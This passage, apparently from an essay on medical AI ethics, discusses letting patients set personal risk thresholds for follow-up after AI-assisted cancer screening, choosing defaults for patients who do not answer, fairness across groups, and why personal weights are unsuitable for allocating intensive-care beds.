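Yu and colleagues note that because asking everyone takes time, researchers usually rely on average utilities from population surveys, which may differ from an individual's. A hospital could reduce the burden by asking only patients whose answer might change the decision. If almost everyone's threshold is between 5% and 20%, a patient with a risk of 1% or 60% doesn't need to answer. Patients whose risk falls within that range could answer twice, since people often change their minds about close decisions. Patients should also be able to override an earlier answer, because someone who usually avoids procedures may want to be more cautious this time and have one.

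Some patients will find the question much harder than others. Many don't know that screening can find cancers that would never have harmed them, so they may overestimate the benefit of a follow-up. Others have no clear preference or don't want to answer. The system needs a default threshold for these patients, who may not be a random group. In the RSNA survey, patients with more than a college degree were twice as likely to accept AI in their screening, and Black and Hispanic patients had greater concerns about bias and privacy. If people who distrust the system also skip its questionnaire, personal thresholds will mostly serve those who trust it. The default should therefore come from a broad sample of patients, including people who needed help to answer.

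A patient's threshold can also affect other people. A hospital does ten follow-ups for each cancer it finds among patients with a 10% risk, and fifty among patients with a 2% risk. When appointments are scarce, a very cautious patient with a 2% risk could delay the biopsy of somebody with a 30% risk. The hospital could use personal thresholds to decide who joins the waiting list, then see the patients with the highest risk first.

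Personal weights are even less suitable for allocating intensive-care beds. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists considerations that may matter when life-saving resources are scarce, including the chance and length of survival, quality of life, dependants and past injustice. If patients could choose their own weights, a young patient might give most weight to length of survival and a parent to dependants, and both would have a claim to the same bed. The hospital needs one rule for everyone who might need that bed, and must set it before knowing who they are.
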